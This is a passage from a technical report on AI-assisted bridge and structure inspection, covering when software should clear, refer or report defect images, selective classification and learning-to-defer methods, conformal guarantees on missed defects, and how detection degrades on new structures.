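Inspection needs a less symmetrical rule, because a miss is far worse than a false report and reviewers miss defects too. Let r be the cost of a review, F the cost of a false report, M the cost of a miss, and β the share of defects that the reviewer misses. The expected costs of the three possible actions are

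clear: p × M

refer: r + p × β × M

report: (1 − p) × F

Referring is cheaper than clearing when r + pβM < pM, which rearranges to

p > r / ((1 − β)M)

Reporting is cheaper than referring when (1 − p)F < r + pβM, or

p > (F − r) / (F + βM)

In this invented example, a review costs 5, a false report 500 and a miss 50,000, and the reviewer's miss rate is 0.2. A false report costs much more here than the false call in the earlier cost rule because it sends a crew to the bridge, while the false call only required a reviewer to look at an image. The software should clear an image if the probability of a defect is below 0.000125, report a defect if it is above 0.047, and refer the image to the reviewer otherwise. The table gives the expected cost of each action at three probabilities.

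| Probability of a defect | Clear | Refer | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 2.50 | 5.50 | 499.98 |
| 0.002 | 100 | 25 | 499 |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 1,005 | 450 |

The middle row represents the average image from a bridge where 0.2% of images show a crack. The software can't clear this image because its risk is too high, as it was under the earlier cost rule.

The upper limit depends heavily on how many defects reviewers miss. If they missed none, the limit would be 0.99, and the software would refer almost every suspected crack. If they missed half, the limit would be 0.019. A reviewer who misses one crack in five is a poor final check on a location with a 10% chance of a crack, and sending a crew straight there is cheaper.

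The same formulas show why an unreadable photograph should not go to a desk reviewer. Suppose the reviewer would miss 99% of the cracks in such photographs, and the probability of a crack is the average 0.002. The expected cost is 100 for clearing the image and 104 for referring it, so the three-way rule would clear it. Taking a new photograph for 20 and then giving it an ordinary review lowers the expected cost to 45, but the three-way rule does not include that option.

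It also generously assumes that a report always resolves the defect and that reviewers raise no false alarms. The first assumption was not true at Fern Hollow, where the city had years of reports about the corrosion. If reviewers wrongly reported 1% of clean images, the limit for clearing would double to 0.00025. The rule also needs calibrated probabilities at both limits. A team without them can find both thresholds by experiment, as it would a single one.

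### How software learns to abstain

The simplest method needs no special training. A team trains an ordinary network, runs it on a calibration set, and chooses two thresholds on the score. Images that score between the thresholds go to a person. The team can also refer images on which the members of an ensemble, or repeated runs with dropout, disagree.

Other methods train the network to abstain. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, gave a network a second output, g, between 0 (abstain) and 1 (decide). With ℓ as the ordinary loss on each image and c as the target coverage, the main part of the training loss is

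loss = Σ(g × ℓ) / Σg + λ × max(0, c − average g)²

The first term is the average loss on the images the network decides. The second is a penalty for deciding too few. Suppose three images have losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0. Deciding all three gives a loss of 0.73. Refusing the hard one lowers the first term to 0.1, but with a target coverage of 90% and λ = 32 it adds a penalty of 1.74, so the total loss is lower when the network decides all three. SelectiveNet also has an auxiliary output that trains on every image, so that the network still learns from the hard ones. The team must choose the target coverage before training, and the actual coverage on images of a new bridge may be very different.

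A third approach adds "don't know" as another class. In *Deep Gamblers* (2019), Liu Ziyin and colleagues used a loss equivalent to

loss = −ln(p_true + p_abstain / o)

where p_true is the probability the network gives the correct label, p_abstain is the probability it gives to abstaining, and o is a number above 1 that sets how little credit abstention earns. If the network gives the correct label 0.2 and abstention 0.6, and o is 1.5, the loss is 0.51. Without credit for abstaining it would be 1.61.

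These methods predict only when the software will be wrong. Learning to defer also accounts for whether the reviewer would be right. The team trains the software on images that have both a true label and a reviewer's past answer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) adds a "defer" output and trains the software to raise that output's score on images the reviewer got right. If reviewers recognise corrosion well but often miss cracks at stiffeners, the software can learn to refer images of corrosion and classify more of the stiffener images itself.

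Learning to defer may minimise total errors, but it is risky in inspection. When neither the software nor the reviewer can see a certain kind of crack, the training gives the software no reason to refer it, so the software may clear an image of a location that needs hands-on inspection. A system that learns to defer should therefore include hands-on inspection as a third option, with its own cost, alongside a decision by the software or by a reviewer at a desk.

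Trained rejectors have not shown a dependable advantage over simple scores. In *Towards Better Selective Classification*, Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) compared SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and a related method on ordinary image classification and found that the gains came from training a better classifier, not from the abstention outputs. Results improved when they ignored those outputs and ranked images by the classifier's own scores. In a broader comparison the same year, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues found that the best method overall was simply to use the network's highest class score.

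Neither comparison used photographs of structures or tested the main advantage of learning to defer, which is that it can learn where the reviewer makes mistakes. Still, a team with few labelled defects should probably start with thresholds on an ordinary score and adopt a trained rejector only if it misses fewer defects at the same number of referrals.

### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows what a team gains by referring more images. The team sorts test images from most to least certain, lets the software decide a growing share of them (the coverage), and plots the selective risk at each share. The risk falls as coverage falls if uncertainty is a good guide to error, and the curve is flat if uncertainty is unrelated to error.

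Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, measured the effect of abstention on errors, though for text and not images. Their software predicted which Telegram messages people would forward widely. It was wrong on 29% of messages when it answered all of them, 23% when it answered the safest-looking 70%, and 19% when it answered half. The 30% that it declined first contained about 44% of the errors, more than a random 30% would be expected to contain, but most of the errors were still among the messages it answered.

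The ordinary curve can be misleading when defects are rare. The table below uses the earlier example of hypothetical software that searched 10,000 images for 20 cracks. The software reports every image scoring above 0.9, which gives 12 correct reports and 10 false ones, and refers images in a widening band of lower scores to a person. The last column uses the costs of 500 for a false report and 50,000 for a miss.

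| Scores referred | Images referred | Coverage | Selective risk (errors) | Cracks cleared | Average cost per decided image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 0.180% | 8 | 40.50 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 95 | 99.1% | 0.131% | 3 | 15.65 |
| 0.2 to 0.9 | 496 | 95.0% | 0.116% | 1 | 5.79 |
| 0.05 to 0.9 | 1,998 | 80.0% | 0.125% | 0 | 0.62 |

The last step removes the last crack that the software had cleared, yet the selective risk rises. This happens because the ten false reports remain and make up a larger share of the images the software still decides. Measuring risk as average cost corrects this.

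Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AURC), which averages the selective risk over all coverages. A variant, excess AURC, subtracts the area for an ideal ranking that refers every error before any correct decision. Both include coverages that no owner would choose, such as 10%, which means referring 90% of the images. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposed multiplying the selective risk by the coverage before taking the area. The product is the share of all cases that the software decides wrongly. In the table, it falls at every step, from 18 per 10,000 to 10, but it still counts a missed crack and a false report equally. For inspection, a plot of defects cleared against locations referred would be more useful than any of these areas.

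### Whether abstention prevents missed defects

It is tempting to assume that abstention makes automated inspection safe, because the software handles the easy images and a person catches the rest. For that to work, the defects the software would have missed must be among the referrals, someone must have time to look at them, and the reviewer must find them. The shares multiply:

misses prevented = share referred × share reviewed × (1 − β)

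If the software refers 60% of the defects it would otherwise have missed, reviewers examine 90% of those, and they catch 80% of the defects they examine, abstention prevents 43% of the misses. These figures are invented, but they show that more than half of the misses can remain even when all three steps work fairly well.

The share of missed defects that the software refers to a person is the least certain of these, because the software often gives a missed defect a confidently low score. The network can score a faint crack as low as clean steel, and a box detector gives no score at all where it draws no box. In Sajedi and Liang's tests, all 50 dropout runs labelled a laboratory roof as part of a bridge.

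Damaged input can produce the same false confidence. Shakhovska and colleagues tested software that combined two kinds of data, such as the text of a Reddit post and information about its author, and then degraded one of them. Giving more weight to the source with the higher confidence score did no better than a plain average, because the degraded source's score stayed high. With the text degraded, both methods were wrong on 45% of posts. A method that also measured how far each source had drifted from its normal data was wrong on 31%. The tests did not use photographs of structures, but they are a good reason to check image quality and unfamiliarity separately rather than relying on the crack score to reveal them.

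For the same reason, some ways of saving computing time are risky. The current version of *Attention Fusion for Bridge Deck Delamination Detection* suggests running repeated dropout only on cases where a single run gives low confidence. That avoids most of the extra computation, but a delamination that the model confidently missed would never get the repeated runs.

High accuracy on the images the software decides does not show that it referred the defects it would otherwise have missed. Suppose 1,000 images include 20 with defects. The software refers 100 images, five of which have defects, and clears the other 900. It is right about 885 of those, an accuracy of 98.3%, but it has missed all 15 of the remaining defects. The referrals still look well chosen, because defects are three times as common among them as among the cleared images. To count the missed defects, someone has to search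 the cleared images too.

The reviewer's miss rate must also be measured on referred images rather than a typical mixture. Referred images are harder by design, and a crack that confuses the software may confuse the person too. In the last row of the earlier table, the software clears no cracks but refers eight. A reviewer who misses one in five would still miss 1.6 of those eight on average.

Reviewers' time limits the number of referrals, whatever the costs are. At the Ghent pace of eight seconds per candidate, 1,998 referrals would take about four and a half hours, which is manageable for one bridge. But referrals do not arrive evenly. Poor light can make most of a flight's photographs unreadable, and an unfamiliar type of bridge can lead the system to refer nearly every image. A few structures may therefore produce most of the work, so an average referral rate of 5% is a poor guide to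 staffing.

If reviewers have time for only 500 images from the example, the practical lower threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.2, and the system passes one crack. It would be worse if the system quietly treated unread referrals as cleared. A referral should stay open until someone resolves it, and the inspection report should list any that are still open.

### A bridge-deck study in more than one version

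The first version of *Attention Fusion for Bridge Deck Delamination Detection* reports an apparently clear success for abstention. When the network decided 80% of the cases and referred the most uncertain 20%, its accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 89.3% for the baseline. The study combines ground-penetrating radar with infrared images to find delamination inside a bridge deck, so its results do not carry over directly to ordinary photographs.

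The paper does not break down the errors in decided cases by class, so this figure is little evidence of safety. In the data, about 77% of locations were sound, 17% had shallow delamination and 6% deep delamination. Out of 1,000 such locations, the network would decide 800 and get about 54 wrong. About 60 of the 1,000 would have deep delamination, and the 54 errors could include most of those or none. The team also pooled data from five bridge decks before splitting it for training and validation, so the result does not show how well abstention would work on a new deck.

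Other results in the earlier text make the concern about misses more concrete. One experiment compared networks with one, four and eight attention heads, which are parallel units that weigh different parts of the input. All three networks had an accuracy of 79.09% and an F1 score of 0.294. The later version happens to include a formula that explains these numbers. If a network labels every location as sound, and a share π of locations is sound, its F1 score averaged over three classes is

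F1 = 2π / (3 × (1 + π))

With π = 0.7909, this gives 0.294. So all three networks almost certainly classified every location as sound and missed every delamination. The AUC rose from 0.469 to 0.613 as the number of heads increased. The earlier text describes this as better calibration, but AUC measures only ranking.

On one deck, 89.5% of locations were sound and only 1.8% had deep delamination. The proposed network was 81.5% accurate there, which is less accurate than labeling every location sound. A simpler network had an F1 score of 88%, compared with 57% for the proposed one.

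The later version contains no experimental results. It describes a much smaller network, with about 0.53 million parameters instead of 14.8 million, and a corrected training objective. It warns that this kind of network may be especially vulnerable when defects are rare, and leaves it to a companion study to test whether the design detects them reliably. The 93.2% therefore comes from a different network and should not count as evidence for the current one.

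### Seventeen bridges near Kyiv

Abstention can also depend on the quality of the data rather than the software's confidence. Shakhovska and colleagues re-analysed published satellite radar measurements of 17 bridges along the Irpin river, where fighting in early 2022 had made the crossings inaccessible. The original study compared radar coherence before and after the shelling. Coherence measures how closely two radar passes over the same place agree, and a large fall suggests that the structure has changed. The study also graded the reliability of each bridge's data from before the shelling.

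A simple threshold on the change in coherence classified ten of the 17 bridges as damaged. Shakhovska and colleagues then checked those ten results against the reliability grades and kept eight. The results for the other two, B11 and B16, relied on unreliable earlier data, so the team deferred both bridges to inspection instead of adding them to the repair queue. They also marked B15 for early verification because its apparent damage was severe but its data were only of medium reliability.

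This is a good model for referring unreadable images, because each referral has an explicit reason that an engineer can check. But the deferrals guarded against false reports of damage, not missed damage. The seven bridges that the threshold classed as undamaged needed the same check, arguably more, because where coherence was already low before the shelling, even severe damage could barely reduce it. Without inspection results for B11 and B16, the example also cannot show whether deferring them was right. Shakhovska and colleagues call the example illustrative because it covers only 17 bridges.

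### Vision-language models and "cannot tell"

A vision-language model can decline in words and give a reason, which would help people decide whether to take a new photograph or consult an expert. Tests that require an answer to every question make it hard to tell whether the model does this reliably.

*BridgeEQA* (Varghese, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from Vermont inspection reports, with 2,200 questions about 200 bridges. The model finishes each task with an answer, a list of supporting photographs and a condition rating from 0 to 9. Varghese and colleagues describe no option to decline. They designed the questions to be answerable, and an automated check scored them 0.996 out of 1 on this. They also excluded reports with fewer than 20 images, partly because these often had incomplete coverage, poor resolution or bad lighting. That makes sense for a test of reasoning, but it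 removes many of the cases in which an inspector would want the model to abstain.

The scoring also rewards guessing. One measure counts any rating within one point of the inspector's as correct, and the ratings cluster between 5 and 7. A model that always answered 6 would therefore score well on many components without looking at them, while one that answered "the photographs do not show this" would score nothing. The models tested, from the Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4 families, are now old, but the scoring would reward guessing by newer models too.

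In this test, some models cited photographs that did not exist, and Varghese and colleagues found that poor citations often accompanied wrong answers. A simple safeguard could therefore be a program that checks whether each cited photograph exists and refers the question to a person if it does not.

A Japanese bridge-inspection system can decline to score a photograph. Yasuno (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Understanding Current Damage and Scoring Priority*, trained a model to describe bridge damage from a photograph and used a set of rules to turn each description into a repair priority. Before the scoring step, a filter could return "No Score due to Low Quality Image", and it did so for 73 of 800 test images.

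The filter checked the model's text, not the image, despite the wording. It rejected 36 descriptions as repetitive and 35 as too short, and the other two rejections were for missing image files. Yasuno had set the minimum length at the 5th percentile of the same 800 descriptions, so about 5% would have fallen below it regardless of how good the model was.

The 727 descriptions that passed were nearly all alike. All of them named the main girder and led to the same priority score, and 724 mentioned exposed reinforcing bars. A second language model, which checked the descriptions for quality, approved every one. Yasuno recognises that the model writing the descriptions had collapsed into a single template regardless of the photograph. The filter caught only badly formed text and passed fluent descriptions of damage that was not in the picture, so its 9% refusal rate is not evidence of caution.

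General tests of vision-language models offer a better design. *Dr. No* (2026) uses two tests that include questions that cannot be answered from the image. UNK-VQA makes questions unanswerable by changing a noun or an attribute, or by pairing the question with the wrong scene, and offers "Unanswerable" as an option. MM-UPD pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version. Its dual accuracy gives credit only if the model answers the first correctly and declines the second, so a model that always answers or always declines scores zero.

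*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) also checks why a model abstains. One language model judges whether a response declines to answer because the image lacks evidence, and another judges whether the response correctly names the missing evidence. Both checks matter to a bridge inspector because the reason for abstaining determines the next step. The inspector needs another photograph if the weld is in shadow, but an expert if a visible mark could be a scratch.

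A bridge version would be easy to build from photographs of known cracks. Each pair could show the same weld at 0.2 mm per pixel, where the crack is visible, and at 3 mm per pixel, where it is not. To pass, the model would have to find the crack in the sharp photograph and ask for a closer photograph when shown the coarse one. The test would also need pairs of uncracked welds, because otherwise a model could pass by reporting a crack in every sharp photograph.

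## Statistical guarantees on the share of defects missed

The cost rule sets the threshold for clearing an image using probabilities that a team can rarely verify. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, sets the threshold from a sample of labelled defects, with a proven limit on the share of defects missed. The limit holds even if the scores are uncalibrated or the model is poor, but only if new defects resemble the sample, which is hard to ensure on structures.

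### A cut-off from ranked scores

The model stays fixed throughout. A team runs it on a calibration set of 99 defects, ranks the scores and uses the fifth-lowest as the cut-off. The software then flags every image that scores at least that high and clears the rest.

Now add one new defect. If all 100 defects are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The software misses it only if it scores below the fifth-lowest of the other 99, which puts it in one of the bottom five places out of 100. The chance of a miss is therefore 5%, or less if some scores are tied. For n defects and a target miss rate α, the cut-off is the score in this place from the bottom, rounded down:

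place = α × (n + 1)

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the same argument to decide when to raise an alert during test flights. Statisticians call the result a coverage guarantee, but this "coverage" is different from the share of images that software decides without referral.

The argument works for any model, however bad. If the scores were random numbers, the cut-off would still catch 95% of defects on average, but it would also flag about 95% of the clean images. A better model gives the same guarantee with fewer false calls.

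### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to errors that are a matter of degree, such as the share of a crack's pixels that the software leaves unmarked. Let λ be the software's level of caution, so that a higher λ means a lower threshold and more flags. Each calibration case has a loss between 0 and 1 that must never rise as λ increases, and R(λ) is the average loss over the n cases. The team chooses the least cautious setting for which

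(n / (n + 1)) × R(λ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

The second term counts the new case as if its loss were 1, the worst possible. If the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α under that assumption, it is at most α whatever the new loss turns out to be. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new case is equally likely to have been any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is also at most α.

With 99 defects, of which the software misses m, the left side becomes

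(99 / 100) × (m / 99) + 1 / 100 = (m + 1) / 100

A target of 5% therefore allows at most four misses, which gives the same cut-off as the ranking. Even zero misses give 1%, so only flagging everything meets a target of 0.5%. The smallest usable calibration set for a target α has 1/α − 1 defects, which is 199 for 0.5% and 999 for 0.1%.

The loss must never rise as the software becomes more cautious, which rules out some natural measures. For example, the share of marked pixels that are false can rise or fall as the software marks more pixels. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for such losses the rule can pick a setting with an expected loss close to the maximum. They suggest replacing each loss with its highest value at that setting or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this fix with correcting only the average curve, which gives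 lower values but omits the allowance for the new case. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the proof into two steps and finds that it depends on stability, which roughly means that leaving out one case should hardly affect the result. The share of defects missed meets the original condition because lowering a threshold can't turn a hit into a miss.

### An average or a stated confidence

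The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected, but the team has only one. If the defects are independent and the cut-off allows four misses in 99, there is a 44% chance that its true miss rate is above 5% and about a 9% chance that it is above 8%.

The same spread appears in a medical test by Angelopoulos and colleagues, who set a limit of 10% on missed pixels in images of gut polyps. They split the images at random 1,000 times, each time calibrating on 1,000 images and testing on another 781. The average share missed was 9.87%, just under the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so the share probably exceeded 10% in nearly half of the splits.

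Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, offer a stricter guarantee:

P(true miss rate ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the accepted chance of drawing a misleading calibration set, often 5% or 10%. The team calculates an upper confidence limit for the miss rate at each setting. It then picks the least cautious setting such that the limit is below α at that setting and every more cautious one.

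When each defect is simply caught or missed, the limit comes from the binomial distribution. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of seeing at most one miss among 99 defects would be 3.9%, and the chance of at most two would be 12%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the team can therefore accept only one miss, not four. The same calculation with no misses allowed gives the 59 defects that Tong and colleagues require for this limit.

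A loss measured as a share needs a more general limit. The simplest one Bates and colleagues give adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the observed average. With n = 99 cases and δ = 5%, this adds 12 percentage points, so a team could not confirm a limit of 5% even with an observed average of zero. Bates and colleagues recommend tighter formulas that account for the variation between cases.

In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) test the hypothesis that a setting's error rate is too high, and accept the setting only if the data reject that hypothesis. The method works even when the loss both rises and falls as the setting changes, and it can limit several types of error at once, such as misses and false calls.

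Trying many settings makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. The usual correction divides δ by the number of settings. With 100 settings and δ = 5%, each would need a p-value below 0.0005, but even zero misses among 99 defects gives 0.006, so none would pass. *Learn then Test* describes a better approach for this case, which tests the settings in order from the most cautious and stops at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%, so one miss is acceptable again. If no setting passes, the owner knows that the software should not clear images.

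For critical members, the stated confidence justifies the extra false calls it brings, because an owner may use one cut-off for years. A calibration set that happened to be unrepresentative would affect every inspection in that time.

### Twelve bridges are twelve cases

The 99 defects in the example are unlikely to come from 99 different bridges. Cracks on the same bridge share its steel, paint and dirt, and the light on the day of the flight, so if the software misses one, it is more likely to miss another. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, describe the same problem with children from the same classroom, and show that the guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction may not hold for a child from a new classroom.

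Their solution treats the groups as exchangeable with each other, and the cases as exchangeable only within their own group. With K calibration bridges, each bridge gets a weight of 1/(K + 1), which its defects share equally. The remaining 1/(K + 1) stands for the new bridge, whose defects all count as missed. A setting qualifies when

(1 + sum of the shares missed on each bridge) / (K + 1) ≤ α

With 12 bridges, the left side is at least 1/13, or 7.7%, even if the software finds every defect. A target of 5% requires at least 19 bridges and a target of 1% requires at least 99, no matter how many photographs there are of each bridge. The team cannot count any bridge it used to train the model.

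The weights also make a miss count more on a bridge with fewer defects. With 12 bridges and a target of 10%, the missed shares can total at most 0.3. Missing one of 40 defects on a large bridge adds 0.025 to that total, while missing one of two on a small bridge adds 0.5, which exceeds the limit. A team that treated 99 defects from 12 bridges as independent would accept four misses and report a 5% guarantee that its data could not support.

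Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, use a few labelled cases from the new group. They pick one calibration group at random, assign its size to the new group and remove it from the calibration set. They use half of the new labelled cases to adapt the scores and add the other half to the calibration set. If each of the 12 bridges has 20 labelled defects and an inspector has already labelled ten on the new bridge, the lowest possible target falls from 7.7% to 5.6%.

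This method assumes that the number of cases in a group is unrelated to what the cases are like. That is doubtful for bridges, because a badly deteriorated bridge probably has more defects and different kinds of defects. The inspector also has to find the ten defects without the software's help, or the ten will include only defects that the software can find.

Even with the right weights, the guarantee is an average over bridges. A miss rate of 5% could mean one missed crack in 20 on every bridge, or every crack missed on one bridge in 20. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (Luo and Zhou, 2025) reports the same unevenness between segmented images, with very high miss rates on some and near-zero rates on others, and develops scores that adapt to each image. *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* (Kazemi Esfeh, Yan and colleagues, 2026) criticises the focus on average error and proposes a method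 aimed at rare, serious mistakes. Neither approach can show how the software would perform on a kind of bridge missing from the calibration set.

The assumption that bridges are drawn at random is itself optimistic. Owners tend to inspect some bridges more closely because they are old or have known problems, and corrections for such differences work only if further conditions hold. The guarantee also does not cover cracks like the three that every inspector at Purdue missed, unless a team plants such cracks or finds them by another method.

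### Tests on steel, polyps and field boundaries

No published study appears to have tested these methods on cracks in bridges, façades or tunnels, and the closest evidence on defects comes from factories. The rail studies are about detecting signals rather than defects. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andeol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) uses images taken from the train driver's point of view, and *Sequential Conformal Risk Control for Safe Railway Signaling Detection* (Andéol and Masséna, 2025) continues that work.

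Shen and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees*, used conformal risk control to limit the share of defect pixels missed on hot-rolled steel. Their images came from a public set of 1,800 small photographs showing six kinds of defect. Before conformal risk control was applied, their main network found only 45% of the defect pixels. They split the images held out from training into calibration and test sets, in three proportions. The table gives the missed shares from the journal version.

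| Target | 30% used for calibration | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.39% | 9.10% | 8.90% |
| 20% | 19.96% | 18.26% | 18.33% |
| 30% | 29.47% | 27.96% | 27.92% |

Eight of the nine results are within the target. The exception, 10.39%, is consistent with the theory, because the guarantee applies to the average and a single split can exceed the target. An earlier preprint reported lower shares, between 8.17% and 9.11% for the 10% target. It gave the cut-offs to only one decimal place, and a coarser search usually ends on a more cautious setting, which could explain the difference.

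Other figures in the journal version are harder to reconcile with the table. According to the text, the missed share for the same network and dataset fell from 43.6% to 30.5% as λ rose from 0.1 to 0.9. But the table gives 9.10% at a λ of 0.538, where the missed share should have been above 30%. The chosen λ also rises as the target loosens, although under the printed formula a higher λ marks more pixels and should go with a stricter target. The text, table and formula cannot all be correct, so the table is weak evidence until someone repeats the experiment.

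Shen and Liu also claim a guarantee on the share of marked pixels that are false. Their proof does not cover this share, because it requires a loss that never rises as the software becomes more cautious, and this one can. They do not report how much clean steel the software marked to meet the limits on missed pixels. Their curves for a second type of network, U-Net, are simulated. They acknowledge that production data may change over time and break the assumption of exchangeability. They could not test this with random splits of one collection.

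Software can also meet a limit on missed pixels while missing a whole crack. In the earlier photograph, the software missed the fatigue crack but would have met a 5% limit exactly. A team can avoid this by counting each physical defect as one case, with a loss of 1 if the software marks less than, say, half of the defect's length.

*Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets* (Mossina and Friedrich, 2025) adds a safety margin around the marked area instead of lowering the threshold. For each calibration image, the researchers count how many times they must widen the software's outline by about one pixel before it covers a chosen share of the true object. They then use the conformal rule to set one margin for all new images. The method needs only the finished outlines, so an owner could apply it to a supplier's software without access to the scores.

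They tested it on medical images. For polyps, the goal was to enclose at least 90% of a polyp in 90% of images. The widened outlines did so in 90.9% of images and covered 1.25 times the original area. Raising the goal to 95% of images increased the area to 3.1 times the original. Enclosing 99.9% of each polyp in 95% of images required 69 widenings on average and increased the area to 4.8 times the original.

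For cracks, the margin would help with a faint edge or a short gap, but not with a separate crack some distance away. Mossina and Friedrich point out that their method can reach distant missed areas only with a very large margin. If the software marks nothing in an image, there is no outline to widen, so the method offers no protection against the miss that matters most, a crack the software fails to detect at all.

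Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation*, address a different uncertainty, whether neighbouring areas belong to one object or several. Their software outlines the object at a given point in an image several times, using different settings. They use a calibration set to find the smallest group of settings for which at least one outline usually overlaps the true object well. They applied this method to farm fields, cells and vehicles. It could also help with cracks, since two separate 25 mm cracks are less serious than one 50 mm crack.

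For some targets, no group of settings is good enough, and the team must accept a higher error rate or a looser overlap. Lu and colleagues note that methods restricted to a single setting fail this way more often. Their guarantee also assumes that the chosen point is inside a real object, so it applies to the shape of a defect that someone has already located and does not limit the share of defects missed.

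### Referral and its price in false calls

A conformal cut-off can serve as the lower threshold for referral. The table applies three requirements to the earlier hypothetical flight of 10,000 images with 20 cracks. It assumes that the fifth-lowest of 99 calibration scores is 0.2 and the second-lowest is 0.05. Review times are based on the Ghent pace of eight seconds per candidate.

| Required limit on misses | Misses allowed among 99 | Cut-off | False calls | Review time for false calls |
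|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on average | 4 | 0.2 | 499 | 1.1 hours |
| 5% with 95% confidence | 1 | 0.05 | 2,000 | 4.4 hours |
| 0.5% on average | No setting qualifies | 0 | 9,980 | 22 hours |

Requiring the guarantee to hold with a stated confidence, rather than only on average, quadruples the false calls, even with the same software and calibration defects. Under the strictest requirement, a person has to look at every image. A larger calibration set could allow a higher cut-off, but only if the software ranks nearly all defects above most clean images.

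The limit applies to defects that the software clears, not to all those that the inspection misses. If the software clears 5% of defects and refers the rest, and reviewers miss one in five of the referred defects, the inspection misses 24% of all defects.

In *Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images Through Class-Conditional Conformal Learning*, Chen and Zeng (2026) tested conformal referral on photographs of factory welds. Their software checks both labels, "sound" and "defective", against a cut-off. If exactly one label passes, the software assigns that label. If both or neither pass, the result is "uncertain" and a person looks at the weld.

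Using one cut-off for both labels is dangerous when defects are rare. Only 100 of the 4,552 test images showed a defective weld. Software that cleared all 100 would be wrong on 2.2% of images, well within a 5% limit on overall error. Chen and Zeng therefore also calibrated each label separately. For their weaker network, they reported a defect recall of 6.9% with the shared cut-off and 86.9% with separate cut-offs. The referral rates were 5.5% and 3.9%, respectively.

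The difference in missed defects was probably much smaller than these figures suggest. Each miss cost 3,000 in the test, so clearing 93% of the defects would have cost about 61 per image. The reported average was only 23, which means that most of the defects outside the 6.9% must have gone to a person. The published costs imply that the software cleared at most about one defect in eight with the shared cut-off and one in ten with separate ones. Separate calibration is still the right choice, because only a cut-off based on defects can limit the share missed.

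Chen and Zeng had 49 defective welds for calibration and used about half of them to set the cut-offs. With so few cases, the limit on the share of defects missed could not go below about 4%.

They also tried a second stage that reconsiders the uncertain images by comparing expected costs. When they multiplied the cost of referral by ten, this stage never referred an image, because reporting a defect always had a lower expected cost. They acknowledge that the guarantee covers only the first stage, not the final decision. An owner who wants to keep the guarantee therefore cannot let a later cost rule clear images that the conformal cut-off would have referred.

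In exploratory runs, Chen and Zeng found that risk-controlling prediction sets often had no workable setting under such unequal penalties and referred too many images to be competitive. That makes the method impractical for a factory, but sending most images to a person may be correct for a critical bridge member with only a few dozen labelled defects.

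## How detection and confidence change on a new structure

A conformal limit on missed defects holds only if new defects resemble the calibration defects, and on a different bridge or building they may not. The review *Deep Learning for Crack Detection* (2025) ran existing models on crack images from outside their training data. Some models missed fine cracks, and others marked harmless features that looked like cracks. The remedy depends on whether the new structure changes how defects look, how common they are, or what counts as a defect.

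### Appearance, frequency and definition

The appearance of a defect changes with the material, paint, light, camera and distance. In their 2026 test on steel bridges, Kompanets and colleagues measured the effect of image detail by adding the resolution r, in pixels per millimetre, to the POD formula for a crack a millimetres long:

ln(POD / (1 − POD)) = −3.446 + 0.881 ln a + 1.058 ln r

For a 50 mm crack, the formula gives a POD of 76% at 3 pixels per millimetre and 61% at 1.5. A camera whose pixels each cover 0.125 mm of steel per metre of distance has those resolutions at about 2.7 m and 5.3 m. With the same software and threshold, a drone that has to stay twice as far away would therefore miss 39% of such cracks instead of 24%.

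Poor light, which is common under bridge decks, can do more harm. Wang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Damage Detection from Low-Light UAV Imagery*, trained detectors on normally lit drone photographs of seven bridges and then artificially darkened the test photographs. The mean average precision of one detector, YOLOv11m, fell from 0.77 to 0.31. A smaller one, YOLOv8n, fell from 0.57 to 0.33, which left it slightly ahead of YOLOv11m on the darkened photographs.

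On a façade, the material may worsen crack detection. *Coarse-to-fine crack cue for robust crack detection* (2025) reports that CrackFormer, a crack-detection network that did well on two other datasets, performed significantly worse on stone surfaces.

Cracks can be more or less common on a new structure even if each one looks the same as before, a change often called label shift. For example, an old bridge may have ten times as many cracks as the bridges in the calibration set.

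The definition of a defect changes with local rules. Rostami and colleagues compare the crack-width classes in American guidance, which change at 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 mm, with those in Ontario's inspection manual, which change at 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 mm. A 0.4 mm crack is therefore in the second of four classes under the American guidance and the third under Ontario's manual. In Germany, inspectors must document cracks that are 0.2 mm or wider, according to *dacl10k* (2023), which introduced a dataset of bridge damage.

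A construction site can change all three at once. Fresh concrete has formwork lines, dust and damp patches that an old bridge lacks, and it may have holes where ties held the formwork together. Holes make up 27% of the labelled defects in the data of Wang and colleagues, so a network trained on those labels would probably flag tie holes too. These flags are useless until the crew fills the holes, but any hole still open after the crew reports the job finished is a defect, even though it looks the same in a photograph.

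### Correcting scores for a new defect frequency

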